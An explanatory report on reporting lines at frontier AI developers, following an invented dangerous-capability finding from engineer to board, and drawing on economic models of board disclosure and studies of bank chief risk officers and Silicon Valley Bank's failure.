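# Who hears about AI safety risk first: board and executive reporting lines at frontier AI developers

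## How a safety finding reaches an AI company's board

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Many also publish a safety framework, which describes how the company runs these tests and what safeguards each result requires. When a test reveals a danger, someone has to tell the people who can delay or cancel the model. A reporting line is the fixed route by which a person or team passes information upward and answers for its work.

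In an executive line, safety findings go to senior management (the chief executive and others who run the company day to day), who decide what the board of directors hears. In a board line, findings reach the directors without senior management having to approve them or being able to edit them. Many companies combine the two. Banks and aircraft makers have faced this choice for longer than AI developers.

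### Boards, committees and senior management

The board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing a company and for appointing and removing its chief executive, but it does not run the business. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body whose guidance many large companies follow, describes the usual division of labour. The board sets the company's direction and decides how much risk to accept. It then gives management the money and authority to do the work, and management reports back on results and risks. A board may also set up committees of a few directors to look more closely at one subject, such as audit, risk or pay. The board decides each committee's powers, which vary widely.

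Directors learn most of what they know about the company from the people they oversee. Non-executive directors, who hold no management job, work only part-time. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they therefore rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell directors what they seem to want to hear. The chief executive is typically the main channel between executives and directors, according to the IIA, and in some countries may sit on the board or even chair it. Other senior managers may talk to directors often, but a director who has never heard of a test is unlikely to ask about it.

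### An invented finding, from engineer to board

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is testing an unreleased model. The engineer places it in a sealed copy of an electricity company's network and gives it ordinary security tools and a single instruction, to take control of the switching system. It succeeds in three of twenty attempts. Real findings can be more serious. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

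**The engineer** knows details that the score leaves out. A time limit cut off five of the failed attempts while the model was still making progress, and in one of the three successes the engineer had repaired a broken tool halfway through. The engineer sends the logs, which contain all of this, to the team lead with a two-page note. An engineer can halt the test and raise the alarm, but ordinarily has no power over the model's training or release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a different custom on Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

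**The team lead** considers the note alongside other test results and judges which level of the safety framework the model has reached. The wording of these levels is open to argument. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle of three cyber tiers includes models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The top tier includes models that devise and carry out new attack strategies against "hardened" targets, given only a high-level goal. Somebody has to decide which description fits the copied network. OpenAI judges this holistically from all the evidence and treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the five interrupted attempts matter a good deal. The imaginary lead, short of space, leaves them out and reports a success rate of 15 per cent. Schuett warns of a stronger pressure to understate risk when the people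 who develop a model also evaluate it, because they want to release it quickly and may play down a bad result without meaning to. The lead can order more tests and withhold the team's sign-off, which may delay a release but does not forbid it.

**The internal review group** consists of senior staff from research, security, legal and policy. OpenAI's equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. The imaginary group reads the lead's report but not the logs. Four members place the model just below the top threshold and two place it above. The group sends up a one-paragraph recommendation to release the model with close monitoring and only to customers the company has vetted. The minutes record the two dissenters' reasons, but the recommendation leaves them out. At this company, the group can advise against a release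 but cannot block it.

A group called a "board" can be a management committee. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for example, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" that oversees its frontier models and reviews decisions about concerns that staff have passed to someone with more authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the board's members are four company officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk.

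**The chief executive** receives the paragraph along with a launch date, a sales forecast and news of a competitor's model. The chief executive is the first person on the route with a decision right, the authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or release. He or she accepts the safeguards, moves the launch back two weeks and lets staff keep using the model in the meantime. Internal use and public release are separate decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates the safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a developer could give a different person the power to stop each activity. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

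The board's safety committee next meets two weeks after the model goes on sale. The chief executive's office has sent it a slide with one line on the subject: "Cyber risk elevated, within the framework, safeguards in place." The slide leaves out the threshold that the model nearly reached and the disagreement about it. Committee members can ask questions. If the board has given the committee power over releases, it could still order the company to withdraw the model, but it is too late to delay the launch.

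**The full board** hears from the committee's chair that the committee has reviewed the new model and has no objection. The board has the widest powers in the reporting chain, including the power to overrule or replace the chief executive, but its members have heard nothing about the three successes, the five interrupted attempts or the two dissenters.

Nobody lied, and most of the cuts can be justified. Directors could not run a company by reading test logs, and a raw log without an expert's comment might falsely alarm or reassure them. The problem is that each person shortened the account for the next reader without being able to see what earlier readers had cut.

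### Being informed, demanding information and deciding

People often say that a board "has oversight" of safety. The phrase can cover three different powers.

A right to be informed obliges someone to tell you certain things, but that person still chooses the wording and often the timing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the head of OpenAI, in September 2026, and sits on that board's safety committee. On the board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, Christiano is an observer, who can listen and speak but not vote. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

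A right to demand information goes further, because its holder can call for the logs or question the engineer without the chief executive present. In the invented case, this right would have been enough to uncover the interrupted attempts if a committee member had had some reason to look beyond the one-line summary. Internal auditors, who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board, have a strong version of this right. Under the IIA's model, they have unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and they make no management decisions.

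A decision right is the power to say yes or no. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the authority to stop a system from the authority to recommend stopping it. They also separate technical control, which is whether anyone can halt the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order the halt. OpenAI built a technical stop in 2026, and its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That speed is useful only if someone with the authority to decide hears of the problem in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the authority to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation.

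Company documents do not always make clear what powers they grant. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will present material changes in that framework to the safety committee of the Foundation's board "for oversight". This wording means the committee will be informed of the changes, but does not specify whether it can reject them.

A company can also bar work from continuing until the required safety documents exist. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration that the company was still building towards. A documentation requirement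 sets when the evidence must be ready, but someone must still have the power to find it inadequate.

### The three lines model

Large companies in other industries commonly sort these roles with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who help and challenge the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and answers to the board. All three lines work at the same time.

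*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three lines model to an AI company. Research leads and product managers own the risks, under the executive in charge of research or product development. A risk team and the legal and compliance team check their work, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process. An audit team is independent of both groups. The invented company's evaluation team could belong to either of the first two groups, depending on whether it works for the executive who wants to release the AI model.

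A risk officer tells the board how large a danger is, and the chief auditor tells it how far it can trust that assessment. In the invented case, the risk officer would have told the committee that cyber risk was elevated, and a good auditor would have told it that the company's summaries left out interrupted tests. The IIA says that risk and compliance teams are part of management and never fully independent of it, whoever they report to.

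In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study that tested whether it reduces risk. Critics say it can create a false sense of security because each group assumes that another is handling the problem. They also say that checkers may not realise they see only what the product teams choose to show them, which is close to what happened to the imaginary review group. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model with a revised version, which the IIA's *Statements of Position* describes as mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says the core structure is unchanged.

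### Dual reporting and the basic designs

Under dual reporting, an officer reports to both the chief executive and the board or one of its committees. Schuett proposes that an AI company's chief risk officer report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The IIA considers a direct reporting line from risk officers to the board fully consistent with its model, and notes that the law requires one at some regulated financial institutions.

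The value of a second reporting line to the board depends on who controls the person's job and pay, and on whether they can meet directors privately. The IIA specifies that the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, serves as their primary reporting line, and meets with them without management present. The head of internal audit may also report to an executive for administrative purposes. A risk officer can have the same dual reporting on paper while depending on the chief executive alone for their pay and job, and meeting directors only when the chief executive is present. That officer would take a larger personal risk in contradicting the official account.

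The table sets out four basic designs, with the route that the invented finding would take under each.

| Design | How the finding reaches directors | Who can shorten or hold back the account |
|---|---|---|
| Executive line only | The chief executive tells the board if he or she thinks it necessary | The chief executive, and everyone below |
| Board committee fed by executives | Executives report to a committee of directors on a schedule or after set events | The executives who write the papers, though the committee can ask for more |
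| Officer with dual reporting | A risk or safety officer tells the chief executive and the committee | The officer, and those who brief the officer |
| Independent channel to directors | An auditor, an outside evaluator or an employee goes straight to directors | Only the person who uses the channel |

These designs govern the flow of information, and under any of them a company can choose separately who decides on releases. A chief executive may make the final decision even if an auditor briefs the directors every month, and a committee that gets all its information from executives may hold a veto. A company may use several of the designs at once and may change them at short notice. For details of who decides on releases, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness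 Framework* by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

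## What theory predicts about boards, executives and withheld information

Economists have modelled how much executives choose to tell a board. Two of their papers bear on whether safety findings should go through an executive or a board reporting line, though neither is about AI or safety. In both, becoming stricter can leave a board knowing less.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

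A board advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs the same information for both jobs. Adams and Ferreira (2007) ask in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* what a chief executive will disclose to such a board.

The chief executive knows things about the business that the directors do not. Sharing them helps the directors give better advice, but informed directors also monitor more intensively and may take over a decision from the chief executive. An independent board monitors more than a friendly one, which is inclined to leave the chief executive in charge, but its advice is no better. The chief executive therefore has more to lose by informing an independent board and nothing extra to gain, and if the board is independent enough, he or she stops sharing. Shareholders may then do better with a friendly board, because the chief executive will tell more to a board that interferes less.

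A simplified inequality captures the choice. The chief executive discloses when

A > (q − p) × L

Here A is what the advice is worth to the chief executive, and L is what he or she loses if the board overrules the decision. The chance of being overruled is p if the chief executive stays silent and q if he or she discloses. In an invented example, A is 10 and L is 40. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of being overruled from 5 to 15 per cent, which adds 4 to the expected loss, so the chief executive discloses. With a strict board, disclosure raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent, which adds 16, so the chief executive stays silent. The strict board therefore overrules the chief executive less often (10 per cent of the time) than the friendly board does (15 per cent).

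Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have one board with those that have two, as large German companies do. Splitting advising from monitoring eases the conflict, because a chief executive can speak freely to advisers who cannot intervene, while a separate board monitors as strictly as it likes. But the advisers must not then tell the monitors what they hear, which is a problem if they learn of a dangerous model that only the monitors can stop. OpenAI's two boards do not divide the work this way. When Fried and Reiter (2026) examined OpenAI in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, all but one of the parent foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

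The argument depends on the chief executive wanting advice. Directors who know little about AI can offer little advice on a test result, so A is small and the chief executive may tell even a friendly board nothing. Expert directors give the chief executive more reason to talk. In the argument, the chief executive is also the board's only source of information, but at an AI developer the engineers who ran the test know the result first.

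It is hard to tell from company data whether friendly boards learn more. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a board's membership and its behaviour are intertwined. For example, a company in trouble may recruit stricter directors, and a researcher could then mistake the directors for the cause of the trouble.

### Why the person with the information often decides

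Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a board and a manager can each investigate a set of possible projects that all look alike at first. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing.

The board learns the facts with probability E and the manager with probability e, and each can raise that probability by spending more effort. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board, and the manager's favourite is worth b to the manager. If the manager's favourite goes ahead, the board gets on average only a fraction of B, written α. If the board's favourite goes ahead, the manager gets a fraction β of b. High values of α and β mean that the two want much the same thing. When the board has the right to decide, the payoffs are:

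Board: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the board's cost of investigating

Manager: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − the manager's cost of investigating

An informed board picks its own favourite option, but an uninformed board approves whatever an informed manager proposes, because a fraction of B, the benefit from its favourite, is better than nothing and a blind choice might turn out very badly. If the board's chance of being informed (E) is 0.1 and the manager's (e) is 0.9, the board makes the real choice only 10 per cent of the time, even though it has formal authority over every decision. The manager makes the real choice 81 per cent of the time, and in the other 9 per cent neither knows enough to act.

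If the board investigates more, the manager makes less effort. The manager works until (1 − E)·b equals the cost of a little more effort, and as E rises, the manager expects the board to ignore more proposals, so preparing them is worth less. If the manager's cost is b·e²/2, then e equals 1 − E. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 then cuts e from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that either of them finds a worthwhile project drops from 91 to 75 per cent. Before counting the cost of the board's extra work, its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70 of B if α is 0.8, but rises from 0.34 to 0.58 of B if α is 0.3. Close supervision therefore helps when the board has good reason to distrust the manager, but can leave the board worse off when it does not.

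Aghion and Tirole then suppose that the manager already knows something that would make the board's investigation easier. If the board has the right to decide, the manager gains from sharing that information only when β is greater than e. A chief executive who has strong evidence about a model and expects the board to delay its launch has a high e and a low β, so has a reason to stay silent. If the two sides largely agree, the board's authority may encourage the manager to share.

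The manager also gains real authority when the board is rushed or overloaded. A board with many subjects to cover investigates each one less, and a board with a short deadline is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, and then have little choice but to accept it.

An uninformed board can still force disclosure if it can verify the evidence. When one option is plainly harmful, the board can refuse to approve anything until the manager produces proof that rules that option out. OpenAI's 2026 proposal that developers document safety before continuing a training run works on the same principle, if someone can check the documents and reject them.

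Aghion and Tirole's warning about close supervision applies to searches for something new. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, they expect more checking to improve behaviour. Safety work includes both kinds of task. A board can safely check whether a team ran a required test, but heavy supervision might discourage the team from looking for dangers that nobody has described yet. An executive who keeps overruling the safety team could have the same effect.

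### Where the models fit AI companies badly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, if nobody knows enough to act, nothing happens and nobody is worse off. But at an AI developer, a training run usually continues until someone stops it, and staff may already be using the model, so a board that hears nothing lets the risk continue.

Neither model includes harm to outsiders. The fraction α measures how far the manager's choices suit the board, so it leaves out people such as the customers of a power company that suffers a cyberattack. A board and a chief executive who agreed about everything could therefore share all their information and still release a dangerous AI model.

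Test results can also usually be reported in part. A manager who reports a true success rate but leaves out the interrupted attempts misleads the board without hiding the result. The manager in Aghion and Tirole's basic model earns a fixed wage, while AI executives often own shares. In an extension with performance pay, the manager works harder and the board checks less, which suits the board if the pay rewards what the board wants. But shares reward commercial success, so a board that checks less because its executives own shares may miss a safety problem.

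### An invented example: four links, two links and false alarms

Both models have two players, but a warning inside a company may pass through several people. *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication* (Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley, 2012) discusses the "hierarchical mum effect", the tendency of subordinates to stay silent or speak vaguely to their superiors. Even if this tendency is mild in each person, its effect adds up as the warning moves up the chain.

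Suppose four people stand between a finding and the board, and each passes on a real warning with probability 0.8. The warning reaches the board with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. A separate route with two people delivers it 64 per cent of the time. If the two routes are independent, both fail 0.59 × 0.36, or 21 per cent, of the time, so together they deliver 79 per cent of warnings. If one executive instead belongs to both routes and makes a single decision for the two, the warning must get past that executive and then past either the three other people on the first route or the one other person on the second. The probability of this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.488 × 0.2), or 72 per cent.

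A route that lets more real warnings through also lets through more false alarms. Suppose each person passes on a false alarm with probability 0.3, and staff raise 5 real warnings and 95 false alarms in one year. On average, the board hears the following.

| Route | Share of real warnings delivered | Real warnings heard, of 5 | False alarms heard, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-person chain | 41% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
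| Two-person route | 64% | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| Both routes, independent | 79% | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Both routes, one shared executive | 72% | 3.6 | 9.1 |

Adding the independent second route to the four-person chain brings the board about 1.9 more real warnings a year and 8.5 more false alarms. With these numbers, the second route is worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than about four and a half times as bad as examining a false alarm. That is very probably true for a model that could help someone attack a power network. It may not be true for minor faults, and directors who hear nine false alarms a year may pay less attention to the next warning.

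Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes the same trade-off in the choice of business projects. If two managers must both approve a project, the company accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. If either can approve it alone, both effects reverse, and each manager should typically set a higher bar because nobody else will check. Sah also suspects that long approval chains especially disadvantage unfamiliar ideas, which people find difficult to explain to one another. Warnings about a new kind of danger may face the same difficulty.

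The example assumes that people behave the same however many routes exist, but they might relax because they expect the other route to carry the warning. If everyone's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the two independent routes together would deliver only 61 per cent of real warnings, less than the two-person route alone delivered at 0.8.

### The arguments for each line

One argument for reporting through executives is that it can discourage managers from hiring weak staff. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, model a company in which a worker who is better than the manager can tell top management so and take the manager's job. A weak manager who fears this may deliberately hire weak staff. Making workers report only to the manager removes the threat, but top management loses information. Depending on the circumstances, the best policy may be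 to close the direct channel, open it partly or open it fully. If an AI company let every engineer go straight to the board, research heads might build timid evaluation teams. However, workers in the model report on the manager's ability. A channel that carries only test results and doesn't influence promotions should be less threatening, although a serious finding can still embarrass the manager who missed it.

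The executive line is clearly faster, since a chief executive can halt a training run in an afternoon, while directors may not meet for weeks. But a company can tell the directors and the chief executive at the same time without making anyone wait for the board's approval. The need for speed is also a better reason to let executives stop a model than to let them release one, because a company can lift a pause the next day but cannot take back a model whose files are already public.

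Executives usually understand the tests better than directors do, and they can ask the engineers what a result means. To bring that expertise onto the board, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts. The committee would also require regular audits. They admit that this would cost young companies money, but think the danger justifies it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that internal audit teams may lack technical expertise too, which is why most industries also use outside auditors.

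The best argument for reporting directly to the board is independence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out that only the board oversees senior management's decisions, and that without it executives may pursue short-term results and ignore risks. A direct line also stops the chief executive from withholding a finding, which is the weak point in Adams and Ferreira's model. But it does not guarantee that directors will act. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that independence is not enough unless directors also have reasons to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny or suitable incentives. Schuett warns that senior management can capture even an internal audit team that formally reports to the board. Banks offer some evidence on whether the formal line matters, because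 some of their chief risk officers report to the board and others to the chief executive.

It is harder to say which reporting line is better for accountability. When findings go to an executive, one identifiable person receives them, makes the decision and can lose their job over it. If findings go to the board, directors cannot later claim they didn't know, but a chief executive may treat their silence as consent.

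Fried and Reiter add that directors whom investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure in the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive in 2023. They found only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where such directors were fully insulated from investors, so the evidence is limited. Both failures also involved directors using a power to make decisions, and a company can give its directors every safety finding without giving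 them the power to override anyone.

When a finding is itself dangerous, confidentiality is a reason to report it to executives rather than the board. A full account of how a model broke into a power network could help someone repeat the attack, and each additional reader could leak it. But directors need to know which threshold the model reached, how confident the testers are and who disagreed, and they rarely need the method. Reporting to the board can also protect the identity of the person raising the alarm. Schuett suggests that internal auditors act as a contact point for whistleblowers, who could then report a problem without going through the managers responsible for it.

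## Chief risk officers in banks: reporting to the board or the chief executive

A bank's chief risk officer measures the dangers created by other people's profitable work, much as a safety team does at an AI developer. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, this officer reported to the board at some US banks and to the chief executive at others. Many other banks had no such officer, or had one who reported to someone more junior. Because the crisis hit all of these banks at once, economists could roughly compare the arrangements.

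### Thirteen banks in the financial crisis

The most direct comparison is in Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 US banks from company filings for 2006 and followed the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008. The governance data predate the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines.

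Small banks rarely disclosed whom the risk officer reported to, so this part of the study covers only 85 larger banks, with median assets of about $10 billion. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The rest formed the comparison group, which combined banks that had no chief risk officer with about 20 whose chief risk officer was in the top management team but, according to the researchers' coding, reported to neither the board nor the chief executive.

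The first outcome was the return on the bank's shares over those 18 months. The second was its total profit in 2007 and 2008 as a share of shareholders' equity at the end of 2006. The estimates below adjust for differences in the banks' size, capital, lending and other features.

| Outcome, in percentage points relative to the comparison group | Officer reports to the board | Officer reports to the chief executive |
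|---|---|---|
| Share return | 24.1 higher | 27.8 lower |
| Share return, also allowing for performance in the 1998 crisis | 29.4 higher | 31.5 lower |
| Profit as a share of equity | 9.5 higher | 16.6 lower |
| Profit as a share of equity, with fewer control variables | 6.7 higher | 11.5 lower |

These differences are large. The first row implies a gap of about 52 percentage points between the two reporting lines, while the average bank among the 85 lost 26 per cent of its share value. The results in the first three rows are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but those in the last row only at the looser 10 per cent level.

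The pattern held when Aebi and colleagues used a different measure of share performance, a crisis period that ran to March 2009, or extra controls for debt and the bank's age. But all these checks rely on the same thirteen banks, or fewer where data were missing, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. In a group of six, a single bank that lost 90 per cent of its value instead of 26 would lower the group's average return by almost 11 percentage points.

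Having the risk officer in the top management team made no significant difference to share returns. Having a risk committee made no significant difference either, until the analysis included how often it met. Banks with a committee then had returns 30.7 points lower, offset by 4.8 points for each meeting in 2006. Taken literally, this means a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee. The average committee met about four times.

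Some of the estimates also linked independent directors, and directors with financial experience, to worse returns. Aebi and colleagues suggest that, before the crisis, boards had pushed banks towards risks that shareholders liked. The earlier studies they review had mixed results on independence. Erkens, Hung and Matos found that, among 296 financial companies from 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns. Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian found the opposite among roughly 300 US banks.

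### Measuring the risk officer's standing

A reporting line may matter less than whether colleagues have to listen to the person who uses it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure this for 72 US bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. Their index combines six facts:

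- whether the bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives
- how his or her pay, without shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

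The index does not include whom the risk officer reports to, so the study cannot show whether that officer should report to the board. An alternative version of the index, which adds whether the managers' main risk committee reports to the board instead of the chief executive, gave similar results.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical step between banks) had tail risk 5.4 per cent lower the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the figure was 13.2 per cent. The improvement is modest, since the average bank's shares would have fallen by between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7 per cent.

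Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis years. In other years the index was unrelated to share returns, so investors may see little reason to pay for a powerful risk officer in normal times.

The index only loosely matches how individual banks fared in the crisis. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.178 beforehand and Citigroup only 0.482, and JPMorgan did fare better. But Wachovia scored 0.830, well above the average of about 0.67, and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. When the crisis began in 2007, 97 per cent of these banks had a chief risk officer, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so having one was clearly not enough to protect a bank.

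Ellul and Yerramilli also split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee. Neither part alone was significantly related to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it is hard to say which part a company should copy.

### Later studies with less encouraging results

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the newer, riskier derivatives. One of their explanations is that traders stopped watching their own risks once somebody else had the job, which is the danger critics see in the three lines model.

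Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) find in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that a new board risk committee does not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. In their view a committee can still be useful, because its task is to keep the bank at the level of risk the board has chosen, which may be high. A safety committee at an AI developer would likewise have the task of keeping the company at its board's chosen level of risk, even if the board had decided to release models quickly.

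### What US law requires

The US Federal Reserve issued Regulation YY in 2014, after Congress ordered tougher rules for large banks. Its section on risk committees, 12 CFR 252.33, covers bank holding companies with average assets of $100 billion or more. eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies With Total Consolidated Assets* gives the text in force in July 2026. A company that grows past the threshold must comply by the start of the fifth quarter afterwards. A parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and has the same reporting requirement.

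The board must have a committee that deals only with risk and reports directly to the full board. It must meet at least once a quarter and keep full records of its decisions. At least one member needs experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial company. The independence tests apply only to the chair, who cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, cannot be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must count as independent under securities rules.

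The chief risk officer must report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer's duties help explain this dual reporting. The officer has to fix weaknesses in risk management promptly, which requires authority over staff who answer to the chief executive, and might struggle to do so if he or she reported only to the committee. The officer also has to tell the committee about weaknesses and new risks, including any that the chief executive created. If the officer reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive could keep bad news from directors.

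The bank studies did not test this compromise, since neither has a separate category for officers who report to both the board and the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues instead recommend that the risk officer have equal rank to the chief executive and that both ideally report to the board. The regulation requires the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, but it does not require the board to hire and fire the officer or meet the officer in private. Internal auditors have both protections under the IIA's standards.

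These duties did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Section 252.33 was last amended in 2019, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026), which covers late November 2025 to May 2026, lists nothing that affects it. The size thresholds may soon rise. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested tying thresholds to economic growth. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* puts the increase at 41.8 per cent, which would raise $100 billion to about $142 billion if the Federal Reserve applied it to the risk committee rule. By October the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge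 Framework* reported that it was considering adjusting fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.

In December 2025, a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a much larger change to its separate guidelines on risk governance. They would apply only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion (OCC, 2025). That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026).

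### Silicon Valley Bank: a risk committee without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, so its parent company was well above the threshold for a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Its deposits grew very quickly during 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a large loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

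According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure, Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The previous officer left the role in April, and a successor started around the new year. Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from 7 the year before, according to the company's 2023 statement to shareholders. Both bank studies use meetings as a measure, and by that measure the committee would have looked unusually diligent.

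The Federal Reserve concluded that the full board did not get adequate information from management about the bank's risks. From July 2022 the bank was failing its own tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of deposits, but management's updates did not properly highlight the problem until November. In April 2022 managers had also changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. This reduced the bank's measured exposure to interest rates, although it still held the same bonds. A director who saw only the new figure could have believed that the risk had fallen.

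The directors also had a source of warnings outside management in the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who told the bank in May 2022 that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all seriously deficient. The review concluded that the board did not hold management to account and often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. Senior executives' pay through 2022 depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The review also criticised the supervisors for acting too slowly.

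The bank had a chief risk officer in 2020 and 2021, when it bought many of the bonds, so the later vacancy can't explain those purchases. Filling the post sooner might have brought the failed tests to the board's attention a few months earlier. But given how directors responded to the supervisors, it is much less certain that they would have accepted a loss on the bonds in the summer of 2022.

### How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

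A cautious chief executive is more likely both to avoid bad loans and to let the risk officer speak to the board, so the reporting line may be a sign of safety rather than its cause. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical method for ruling this out. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule it out by studying how banks strengthened their risk management after the 1998 financial crisis in Russia. They predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made, and stronger risk management was still linked to lower tail risk. Even so, they think that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. They also found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management any more than others did. If a bank's habits are that persistent, a law that gives its risk officer a second reporting line may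 change little else.

Share returns are also a poor measure of safety because they reflect shareholders' losses but not those of taxpayers, borrowers or customers. Wells Fargo had the highest score of 72 banks on Ellul and Yerramilli's index before the crisis. In 2016 regulators fined it because its staff had opened many accounts without customers' permission. An AI developer's shares could likewise do well while its models harmed people who had never bought anything from it.

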